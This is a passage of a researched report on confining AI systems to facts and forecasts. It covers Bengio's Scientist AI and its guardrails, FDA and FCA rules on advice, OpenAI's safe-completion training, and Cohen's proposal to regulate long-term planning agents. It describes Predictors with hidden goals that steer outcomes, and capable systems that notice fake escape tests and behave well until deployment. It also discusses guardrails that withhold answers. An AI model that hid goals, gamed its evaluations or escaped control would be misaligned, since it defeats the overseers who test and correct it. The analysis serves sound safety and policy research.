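
The table gives the results for one night, and for a town that stayed dry on ten independent nights with the gate in the same position each night.

| Gate position | Probability, given one dry night | Probability, given ten dry nights |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | 25% | 1% |
| Half open | 35% | 25% |
| Fully open | 40% | 75% |

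The sampled plan is close to a random choice when the goal is easy, but when the goal is demanding it is usually the plan an optimiser would have picked, which floods the farms. This happens even though the system only reports conditional probabilities, because the question includes a goal and the answer is selected to meet it. The other worry is that if a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, the likeliest plans would be those that exploit a loophole in the rules.

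Their first remedy is to ask about a world in which the answer has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. Like the counterfactual oracle, this protects the reader from manipulation, but without any real erasures. It fits plans awkwardly, since a plan that somebody deletes has no effects. The question would have to specify that the keeper hit on the same plan independently. The imaginary world must also be consistent with the data. A conditional probability is a ratio,

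P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

and if x is impossible this becomes 0/0. Training then doesn't determine the answer, which leaves room for a hidden goal to influence it.

The second remedy is a *guardrail*, another copy of the Scientist AI that checks the plan before anyone can act on it. It estimates the probability that the plan violates at least one plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and blocks the plan if that probability is too high. Suppose the rule is "protect the public from flooding", and the planner suggests cutting the levee. Saving the large town at the village's expense complies with the rule on one reading and clearly violates it on another. The guardrail can block the plan without deciding which reading is right. It should also reject questions whose premises are nearly impossible.

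A guardrail is a better check than the planner's own preview because it is not designed to find a plan that works. But a wide search will still tend to turn up plans that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. The 2025 paper calls for more research on whether guardrails could guarantee the safety of powerful agents.

### The Predictor, the scaffold and the guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a more precise argument about one component, the Predictor.

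Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, begin with the data. They give the example of a company that says its product is safe. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like the company's. The Predictor's data would record only that the company made the claim on a certain date. Whether the product is safe is a separate, unobserved fact, whose probability the Predictor must estimate from all the evidence. The aim is to explain what people write without learning to imitate their goals.

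The Predictor, Q, takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability, Q(y | x). It is trained to match the probability that Bayes' rule gives from a fixed dataset and fixed starting assumptions. The developers may not reward, adjust or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. Rewarding it for a user's thumbs-up would break this rule, and so would choosing between two saved versions by how well their published forecasts came true. Developers can use results observed later only as ordinary evidence in the dataset for a new training run.

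Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of this neutrality, in which swapping future events that the starting assumptions treat alike makes no difference. In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts affect the direction. A Predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 in the mirror-image way. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. So the symmetry rules out many hidden goals but not all, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry is difficult to test from outside.

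In the last stage, deployment, any goals belong in the scaffold, where people can inspect them. The guardrail compares the probability, p, of some harmful event, H, if the system releases an answer with the probability of H if it gives no answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a set amount, α, or more.

Suppose the keeper will follow the system's advice, and will leave the gate shut if there is none. The changes in log-odds are:

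| Advice | If H is a flood in the town | If H is a flood on the farms |
|---|---|---|
| Half open | −1.33 | +1.69 |
| Fully open | −2.54 | +4.30 |

With α set at 1, a guardrail against floods in the town releases either piece of advice, but one for the farms withholds both. The gate then stays shut, and the town floods with probability 0.40. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to the designers and call it a very difficult question. They also assume that silence is the cautious option, though it will often be risky for someone who has to set a gate before nightfall. They say that situations in which silence is risky need separate analysis.

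The Predictor accepts only statements that are true or false. "Red is the best color" doesn't qualify, except as a record of somebody's preference. "Half open is the best setting" likewise wouldn't qualify until the keeper said how much worse a town flood is than a farm flood. The keeper therefore has to state the objective, but can still use the answers to put together a plan.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

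Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, by more than a chosen limit. The comparison is with a system that never answers, and the probabilities are those of the ideal Bayesian target. At every step of training, they prove that

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The Predictors that random initialisation could produce, before any training, can be grouped into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian target. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any of these bands. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within any band.

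If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous Predictors at most 100 times more common within a band, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in ten million. If training makes them a billion times more common, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The proof is short, because an average over the bands can't exceed the bound for the worst band, but it is harder to show that the initial fraction and the multiplier are both small.

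Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. The paper presents this calculation as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume that errors are independent.

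The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A Predictor that fails to recognise gradual manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one in a thousand Predictors has this flaw, about one in a thousand is dangerous, however many users there are. According to the paper's appendix, danger could be much more common if the training loss hardly penalises the harmful errors.

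On their account, C_bad should be small because nothing in training refers to the consequences of answers. Training could then favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental link with something it does measure, such as accuracy. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody can calculate either factor directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove the claim.

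The paper also offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt this one. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the ideal target, so it is safe if the ideal target is safe behind the guardrail. But the ideal target has to be safe there for the whole deployment, and small risks can accumulate. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.1, and the increases add up, a guardrail with α at 0.1 would release them all. If the probability of disaster started at 1 per cent, it would rise to nearly 60 per cent.

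The bound covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It excludes:

- people misusing an honest Predictor;
- the safety of agentic scaffolds built around it;
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation;
- hostile queries, and tampering with the data or starting assumptions;
- several Predictors interacting.

The exclusion of scaffolds matters most for plans, programs and policies. A scaffold that asks the Predictor about each gate setting and then moves the gate to the best one is an agent, even if the Predictor is disinterested. The argument also concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it does not cover an answer containing the design for a garage bomb, which could do harm without any coordination.

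### Objections and replies

A system trained to be accurate might learn to make the world more predictable, like the forecaster that preferred the bank to fail. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor's answers can't change its fixed dataset, so it gains nothing from their effects. If several forecasts would each come true, the scaffold chooses between them by an auditable rule, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm. This reply is good as long as developers keep to the training rule. Commercial pressure could make that difficult, because user feedback is cheap to collect and improves sales. Customers would also favour companies whose forecasts suited them, which would select systems by the consequences of their forecasts, outside any training run.

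The Predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal, a problem researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*. The proposed defence is an "Explainer", which generates intermediate statements that bear on the question. The Predictor assigns each a probability, and these probabilities determine the final answer. An explanation that sounded good but didn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues admit that this is a partial solution, since a network may encode beliefs that can't be expressed in words. They use the bound to argue that such beliefs could cause serious harm only through the coordinated errors they consider rare.

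Another objection is that useful systems have to act. They run experiments, search databases and adapt to what they find, so a pure predictor might be less competitive. The reply is that the scaffold can do all this while the Predictor stays neutral. But if developers train the Predictor on feedback from its own actions, the safety argument no longer applies. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for whatever is given up to make a system safe, including performance. The higher the tax, the more tempting it is to skip the safety measures. The tax on Scientist AI is unknown, and could be large if agents trained on the results of their actions turn out to be much better at ordinary work.

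### What researchers have built so far

The counterfactual oracle has worked in a toy experiment with one small network. Scientist AI is at an earlier stage, since the 2025 paper is a research plan. The short-term plan is to adapt existing language models as guardrails by training them to give short explanations for their risk estimates. The long-term plan is to train a Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that began by imitating people might have absorbed human goals.

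The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It lists requirements for converting raw text into attributed claims, but gives no finished method for doing it. It suggests retraining an ordinary language model on converted data to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. Dung and Mai likewise think it will take substantial experimental work to find out whether Scientist AI can be combined with companies' current training methods.

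Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one of several safeguards, alongside limits on permissions, independent checks and monitoring. In their example, an agent, rather than the Predictor, writes a plan to install a software patch. The Predictor answers consequence queries about the plan, estimating how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The surrounding software then compares these estimates with limits people have set.

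## How law and company rules separate information from advice

Most of the designs above exist only on paper or in toy experiments, but regulators and companies already have working rules about which answers count as information rather than advice. In medicine, finance and law, almost anyone may explain the facts, but only some people and products may tell someone what to do. These rules draw a line between kinds of answer, although nobody wrote them to contain an oracle, and several regulators and companies have recently moved that line.

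### A list of treatments or one treatment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In December 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that advises clinicians, by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions, and a software function must meet all of them to escape regulation:

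1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from something like a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

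The first two conditions concern the software's inputs, and the other two concern its output and who reads it. Officials explained how they read the third condition in a public briefing, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Software may give a professional a list of options, a prioritised list, or a list of next steps to consider. It fails the condition if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive".

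The FDA's line depends on how much room the answer leaves for the doctor's judgement, not on whether the query is factual or asks for a plan. To put treatments in order of priority, the software has to rank actions, as it would for any plan query. A full ranking of three gate positions carries more information than naming the best one (2.6 bits against 1.6), because it also identifies the runner-up. Conversely, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble names no action, yet the FDA's examples treat it as failing the third condition. A list shows the doctor that alternatives exist, but a doctor who always picks the top item gives the software as much influence as a directive would.

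The line between information and advice has also moved. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 guidance treated a function as a device if it gave the user a "single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list of options or complete information. That reading produces odd results when only one option is suitable. Software that named the only suitable antibiotic would be a device, but software that listed the same drug above several poor ones might not be.

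In January 2026 the FDA dropped that wording, though the statute did not change. A specific output still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog calls the change substantive but "a bit confusing". The FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulatory shift.

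The FDA briefing gave pairs of cases, one on each side of the new line. In all of them, the FDA assumed that only one output is clinically appropriate.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Recommends a specific approved antibiotic, from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of one in the next 24 hours |
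| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Writes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, including possible drugs | Also analyses brain scans |

The treatment plan fully answers a plan query, and even takes the patient's preferences into account. The FDA tolerates it because a clinician should review, revise and finalise it. The agency treats heart risk and back pain differently because of how soon somebody has to act. It warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, grows when there is no time to consider anything else. The software then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

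The exception for a single appropriate option has a weakness, because the software itself may compare the options and rule out all but one. The doctor then sees one treatment and no alternatives to compare it with, so keeping the doctor in charge depends almost entirely on the fourth condition. The law does let the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring a function back under regulation, after giving notice and taking comments, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

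The exemption doesn't cover software for patients. The 2022 guidance had already dropped a policy of not enforcing the rules against some decision support for patients and caregivers, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported. Other FDA policies now govern that software, and under some of them the agency again chooses not to enforce the rules. It makes sense to treat patients and doctors differently, because a patient who asks which drug to take is less able to check the answer. As a result, software that gives the same answer can be exempt if it is for doctors but not if it is for patients.

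### An account or a fund

In the United Kingdom, firms may give financial guidance without authorisation from the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but need it to make a "personal recommendation". Broadly, this means recommending a particular investment as suitable for the customer, or on the basis of the customer's circumstances. According to the UK government's *Targeted support consultation response*, a firm that suggests opening a stocks and shares ISA, a tax-free account that can hold many different investments, is giving guidance and needs no authorisation. Recommending a specific investment product to hold in the account may require authorisation.

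The rule depends on how precisely an answer identifies what to buy and how closely the answer fits the buyer. As in medicine, the rule doesn't separate facts from plans, since "Open an ISA" is still advice about what to do.

In 2026 the UK added a category between information and advice, called targeted support. Authorised firms may now offer ready-made suggestions for groups of consumers in similar circumstances, according to Freshfields' *FCA unveils near-final rules for targeted support in pensions and retail investments*. A firm needs a new permission to do this and must stop short of a personal recommendation, as Peter Lovegrove explains in *FCA confirms targeted support framework under PS25/22*. The FCA's board confirmed the rules on 26 February 2026, according to the FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025), and Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support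 rules* gives their starting date as 6 April.

For example, a firm might write one suggestion for everyone in their forties who keeps more than a year's wages in cash and has no expensive debts. Every customer who fits that description gets the same suggestion, whatever their other circumstances. This resembles the low-bandwidth oracle, because people can check every possible answer in advance and the customer's details only select one of them.

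The difference between a group and a person is a matter of degree, though. If a firm sorts a million customers by yes-or-no questions that each split every group in half, ten questions produce groups of about a thousand people, and twenty produce groups of about one. A chatbot that has talked to somebody for half an hour may know far more than twenty facts about them, and could put them in a group of their own. The requirement that suggestions be ready-made is therefore the more useful part of the rule for an AI system, because a firm can show that it wrote and checked an answer before the customer turned up.

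According to an FCA passage quoted in Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025), firms must also have reasonable grounds to think that the support would leave the client better off than no support. The guardrail around Bengio's Predictor similarly compares answering with silence, but with silence as the cautious option. The British reform responds to the opposite concern, an "advice gap" in which people go without help because it is scarce or expensive.

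Ready-made suggestions can still hurt people whom a personal adviser would have protected. In an invented example, 90 out of 100 people gain £200 a year by following a suggestion, and the other 10 lose £500. The average gain is £130, so the firm has good grounds to offer it. An adviser who asked more questions might have warned the 10 who lost money. But if none of the 100 would have paid for an adviser, the realistic alternative was no help for any of them. The boundary is also not settled, because the FCA planned to consult on simplifying its rules on investment advice.

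### Advice that needs a licence

Lawyers usually distinguish legal information, which explains what the law is, from legal advice, which applies it to somebody's case. "How long does a tenant have to appeal against an eviction?" is a request for information, while "Should I appeal?" is a request for advice, because the answer depends on that tenant's evidence, money and alternatives. If a tenant uploads a landlord's letter and asks "Is this notice valid?", that is a factual query in this report's terms, since the tenant isn't asking what to do. But answering it means applying the law to the tenant's own facts, which is the sort of work people hire lawyers to do.

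Since October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* have forbidden using its products for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", including legal and medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. On a plain reading, a company that sold tenants individual advice written by ChatGPT, with no lawyer involved, would break the rule, but a law firm whose lawyers checked the same drafts would not.

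The rule restricts customers rather than what ChatGPT will answer. The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools work as before and that users can still ask them for legal, medical and financial advice. The firm regards the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability by warning that the output may be wrong and is no substitute for a professional. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes Google and Anthropic as protecting themselves with similar disclaimers.

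The FDA's fourth condition puts the burden on the software's maker, which the American statute exempts only if the software is meant to let a professional check its reasons. OpenAI's terms instead put the burden on the tenant, who has to recognise that the answer is tailored advice, know that giving such advice requires a licence, and find a lawyer. A tenant who could easily do all that would have had less need to ask. OpenAI's rule is poor evidence that a company can keep information separate from advice, because the model still gives both.

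### General guidance without the working details

OpenAI trains its models to hold back when an answer could help someone do serious harm. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. Its old policy on wrongdoing required models to refuse any prompt that sought "advice or instructions" for it, or came too close to doing so. In effect, this banned plan queries within one subject. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this approach with safe-completion training, which *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes.

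The policy's test is now "meaningful facilitation", which means that an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Giving procedures, troubleshooting help, sensitive data or ideas can all count as facilitation. For example, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods of car theft, but not targeted help with stealing a car. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

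The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples in which another model consulted the written policy before answering. These teach it to choose among a full answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a polite refusal that suggests alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning. Each response gets a score for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

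r = h · s

A response can earn points for helpfulness without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining the risks or suggesting something safer. The table applies the formula to four possible responses to a request for dangerous details.

| Response (invented scores) | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full working details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| A general explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
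| The same, with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The formula scores the general explanation above both the full details and the bare refusal, as OpenAI intended. But because it multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, the answer with slightly too much detail scores highest. Yuan and colleagues reserve intermediate safety scores for borderline violations of low severity, so extra helpfulness can't make up for a serious violation. Even so, the model can get a higher reward by giving up a little safety for enough helpfulness, which is looser than the strict adherence to policy that the paper aims for.

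In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the electric current, wiring and misfire probability needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 supplied the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers. The request consists of factual and consequence queries, but the figures would make somebody's plan work. An overview of how thieves steal cars describes plans. A filter that allowed facts and blocked plans would have reversed both decisions, allowing the figures and blocking the overview.

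To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. A model graded the answers to about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of what was safe.

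| What human reviewers judged | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: answer rated the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answer rated the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence, and it shows a clear gain in helpfulness but mixed results on safety. In the automated grading, the safe-completion version was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, but slightly less safe on openly malicious ones. The remaining mistakes also became milder. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

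Everyone who wrote the paper works at OpenAI, and the answers in the test had no real consequences for anyone. Reviewers still rated one answer in ten as unsafe, though some of these ratings may reflect disagreement with OpenAI's policy. But the results suggest that a model can learn to adjust how much detail it gives, which is a finer distinction than any rule about whole categories of request.

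### Systems that only write plans

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposes regulating any "long-term planning agent", regardless of what it is asked. Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Cohen for a podcast that September, gave the definition as an algorithm "designed to produce plans" that prefers plan A to plan B when it expects A to be more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon.

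The definition does not require the system to carry out its plans, so it covers a planner that only displays them. It would also cover Karnofsky's program if a user gave it a distant enough goal. When Cohen described the law he wanted, he spoke of forbidding people to run algorithms that "would produce arbitrarily competent plans", above a level of computing power at which they might escape human control. That wording does not require the system to act either, though his central example, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to pursue long-term goals, might suggest that it must.

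The definition excludes a route planner or an adviser on tonight's gate setting because their horizons are too short. It also excludes a forecaster that doesn't rank plans, and Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, however capable they became. His earlier design, Boxed Myopic AI, seems to fall outside the definition too, because it works with a person in a sealed room and optimizes only for rewards it receives before the door opens.

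Systems that run a model in a loop are harder to classify. If a scaffold prompts a model with "what next?" every hour for a year, the model may only ever compare plans for the next hour, while the model and scaffold together pursue a goal for the whole year. Whether the law applied would depend on whether "algorithm" meant the model alone or the model together with its scaffold.

CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre, quotes the proposal's rule that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). The reason is that nobody can test such a system safely. A realistic test of whether it would escape has to give it a real chance to escape. If the chance is fake, a capable system may notice and behave well until it is deployed.

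Cohen told Kraus that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", and that the law would inevitably stop some of them. To decide which systems are capable enough to forbid, he suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources, including computing power, needed to train systems that have them. He called computing power a crude measure. It also can't show whether a system is a planner, since a weather model can use as much as an agent. He considered the chatbots of the time weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. The coding agents described earlier, which may work for hours towards a goal, fit the definition of a long-term planner better.

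Osogami's *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Under this approach, a planner that relies on a person to carry out every step would presumably face little regulation, however distant its goals. Cohen's definition fits better if most of the danger comes from the search for a plan, as Yudkowsky and Wentworth believe. Osogami's approach makes more sense for a program that moves the gate by itself all night, even if it plans no further ahead than dawn.

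### Applying the tests to a single question

To build one of these rules into an AI system, a developer would need a test the system could apply when it receives a question.

| What the test turns on | Where it appears | Could a system apply it to one question? |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the answer fits one person | UK personal recommendations, OpenAI's advice rule | Often, from the details in the conversation |
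| The number of options in the answer | The FDA's 2022 guidance | Yes, by counting them |
| Whether the reader can review the reasons | The FDA's fourth condition | Partly, because it can give reasons but can't see who is reading |
| The stakes and the time available | The FDA's 24-hour example, safe-completions | Roughly, by estimating them |
| How the system chooses among plans | Long-term planning agents | No, because the answer is the same for every question |

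Counting the options in an answer is the easiest test to automate but the least informative, because a system can list two bad options below the one it recommends without changing what the reader does. Judging how closely an answer fits one person is harder than it looks. The question "Should I fix my mortgage rate?" contains no personal details, but a system with access to the user's earlier conversations can still tailor its reply.

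Reviewability is the factor most closely tied to effective control, but it depends on who reads the answer. A patient and a doctor with the patient's records could both ask "Which antibiotic is best for a kidney infection?", but the doctor is better able to check the answer. The FDA handles this by looking at the software's intended user, which works for a product made for clinicians but not for a chatbot that anyone can open.

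If the keeper asks "Where should we set the gate tonight?" and the system replies "Half open", the rules lead to different conclusions about the reply. It would cross the line from information to advice, by analogy with the 2022 medical guidance, because it gives a single specific output. OpenAI's advice rule would not apply unless keeping a sluice required a licence. Safe-completion training would let the system answer in full, because nothing suggests that the keeper means any harm. One night is also too short for the system to count as a long-term planning agent. The reply would be acceptable under a version of the FDA's fourth condition if the keeper could read the forecasts behind it and had time to check them before the water rose. The system would have to ask the keeper whether both were true, or be told in advance.

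## Why users and developers move from facts to action

Suppose two companies sell software to sluice keepers. One product answers only factual and consequence queries, so it forecasts the rain and predicts what each gate setting would do. The other also recommends a setting, and moves the gate if the keeper allows it. People who expect the second product to drive out the first often run three claims together:

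- The restriction makes a system less useful.
- Competitors won't accept the restriction.
- Nobody can build a capable system that stays restricted.

Any of these could be true without the others. Catalytic converters make cars more expensive, for example, but every manufacturer fits them where the law requires them.

### People as the slow step

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two arguments for the claim about usefulness. The simpler one is that people are slow and costly intermediaries. He points out that drivers want to be at their destination without having to drive, and want good directions only as a means to that.

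Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a limit on what removing the intermediary can achieve. If a person accounts for a share f of the time a process takes, the process without that person is at most

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. A trader who causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading program's decisions keeps it at half its possible speed, which Branwen calls a crippling disadvantage. If a sluice keeper spends one minute of each hour on the gate decision, removing the keeper saves less than 2 per cent of the time. The real saving is the wage of somebody who has to stay awake all night.

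People can also make the decisions worse. In advanced chess, where human players team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Branwen, from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess has a clear winner, so players could see when their own choices were hurting the team. Operators of a sluice would find this harder to see, because the town and the farmers disagree about what counts as a good result.

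Recent figures from Anthropic's workforce fit the argument about delay. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the AI agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If so, by the formula, agents that never wait could work up to five times as fast. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for human input makes up 80 per cent of session delays, not of session time, which would make the possible gain smaller.

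Anthropic sells these agents. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) notes that the paper doesn't discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer. People also use some of the waiting time to read the work and decide what should happen next, so removing it would remove those checks.

### Choosing what to compute and what to learn

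Branwen also argues that agency improves the answers themselves. A system that can choose its own data, computations and experiments should learn more from the same effort than one that cannot. Suppose the keeper wants to know, to the nearest centimetre, the river level at which the lower farm floods, and can test levels on a scale model across a range of 1,024 centimetres. A system that chooses each level after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and finish in 10 tests. It would typically need about 2,000 if the levels were picked at random.

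He also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. As he acknowledges, the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't show how large any advantage is, and it compares only performance. An agent that could behave like a tool won't necessarily do so when its owner would prefer it.

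Many of his examples come from the neural network research of the time, and they have held up unevenly.

| What the system chooses | Position in 2026 | Does the choice affect the outside world? |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to concentrate on | Central to today's language models, as "attention" | No |
| How long to compute | Common in models that reason before answering | No |
| Which outside sources to consult | Common, through web search and other tools | Very little, if it only reads |
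| Which data to learn from | Mixed, because language models first learn from text that people have already written | Only if it gathers new data |
| How to design other AI systems | Growing fast, but in a different form | Yes, through the systems it helps to build |
| What to try, so as to learn from the result | Standard in the later stages of training | Yes, unless it practises in a game or simulation |

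Attention and variable computing time have been very successful, but they are weak evidence that tools must become agents. A system that answers only factual queries can concentrate on the important words in a question and compute for an hour without affecting the river. Branwen counts these internal choices as actions because the system selects among alternatives. But effective control depends on whether the system selects among outcomes in the world, which most of its internal choices don't involve.

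AI that designs AI is a stronger example. In 2016 this mostly meant a program that tried different layouts for a neural network. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task here means carrying it out from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic is measuring its own product, but a system confined to factual answers could not do the work it describes.

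Branwen's essay underestimated how much a system could learn passively. He wrote that a tool AI only gives its best guess from a fixed dataset and cannot improve itself beyond that. Language models later learned to translate, program and give advice largely by predicting text. In a later addition, he noted how well GPT-3 could imitate agents through text prediction alone. Developers have still found it worthwhile to add reinforcement learning afterwards. AlphaGo's training followed the same order. It reached professional level by predicting human moves, then surpassed all human players by playing against itself.

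Passive learning has another weakness that matters for the restricted sluice product. Experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records of their work contain hardly any examples of them. Branwen notes that Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to strategies so poor that no human would play them. The sluice's logbook probably has no record of a keeper cutting the levee, so a system trained on it would be unreliable if asked what cutting the levee would do. An agent could find out by cutting it, but a simulator could supply some of the missing experience without a flood.

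### What people ask for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. They used a language model to sort the messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means wanting ChatGPT to produce something, and "expressing" covers the rest.

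| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, over the whole period | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Work-related | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| All, in late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |

About half of all messages were questions, and their share grew over the year. These figures look encouraging for the company that sells only facts and forecasts, but some of the growth may come from people taking their other requests elsewhere. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12 per cent of messages to around 5 per cent. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and other software outside ChatGPT, which the study did not cover.

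"Asking" is also much broader than factual and consequence queries. The examples the researchers gave their classifier show that the two schemes match poorly.

| Example | Category in the study | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|
| "Who was president after Lincoln?" | Asking | Factual |
| "How do I create a budget for this quarter?" | Asking | Plan, unless a standard procedure exists |
| A request for a project timeline with milestones and risks | Doing | Plan |
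| A request for the files that set up and run an app | Doing | Code |
| "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" | Doing | None of the five |

A plan query can count as either asking or doing. Chatterji and colleagues treat advice on recovering from a sports injury as asking, but a customised recovery plan that the user could print as doing. The search for a good plan may be the same in both cases, so the difference is mainly in the format. The study has no separate category for consequence or policy queries. About 40 per cent of the work-related messages it counts are writing, which fits the five kinds of query badly. A rewritten email affects somebody only after the user sends it, much as a program has effects only when it runs, but the email's recipient is free to respond in any way.

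The published shares give a rough idea of how much asking goes beyond looking things up. By the summer of 2025, asking made up about 52 per cent of messages, and "seeking information" made up 24 per cent. Even if every message about information was asking, more than half of the asking concerned other topics. Tutoring, which is presumably mostly explanation, could account for another 10 percentage points, leaving about 18 for everything else, including how-to advice and health. Some messages counted as seeking information are also plan queries, because the category includes products to buy, and "Which laptop is best for a student?" requires a ranking.

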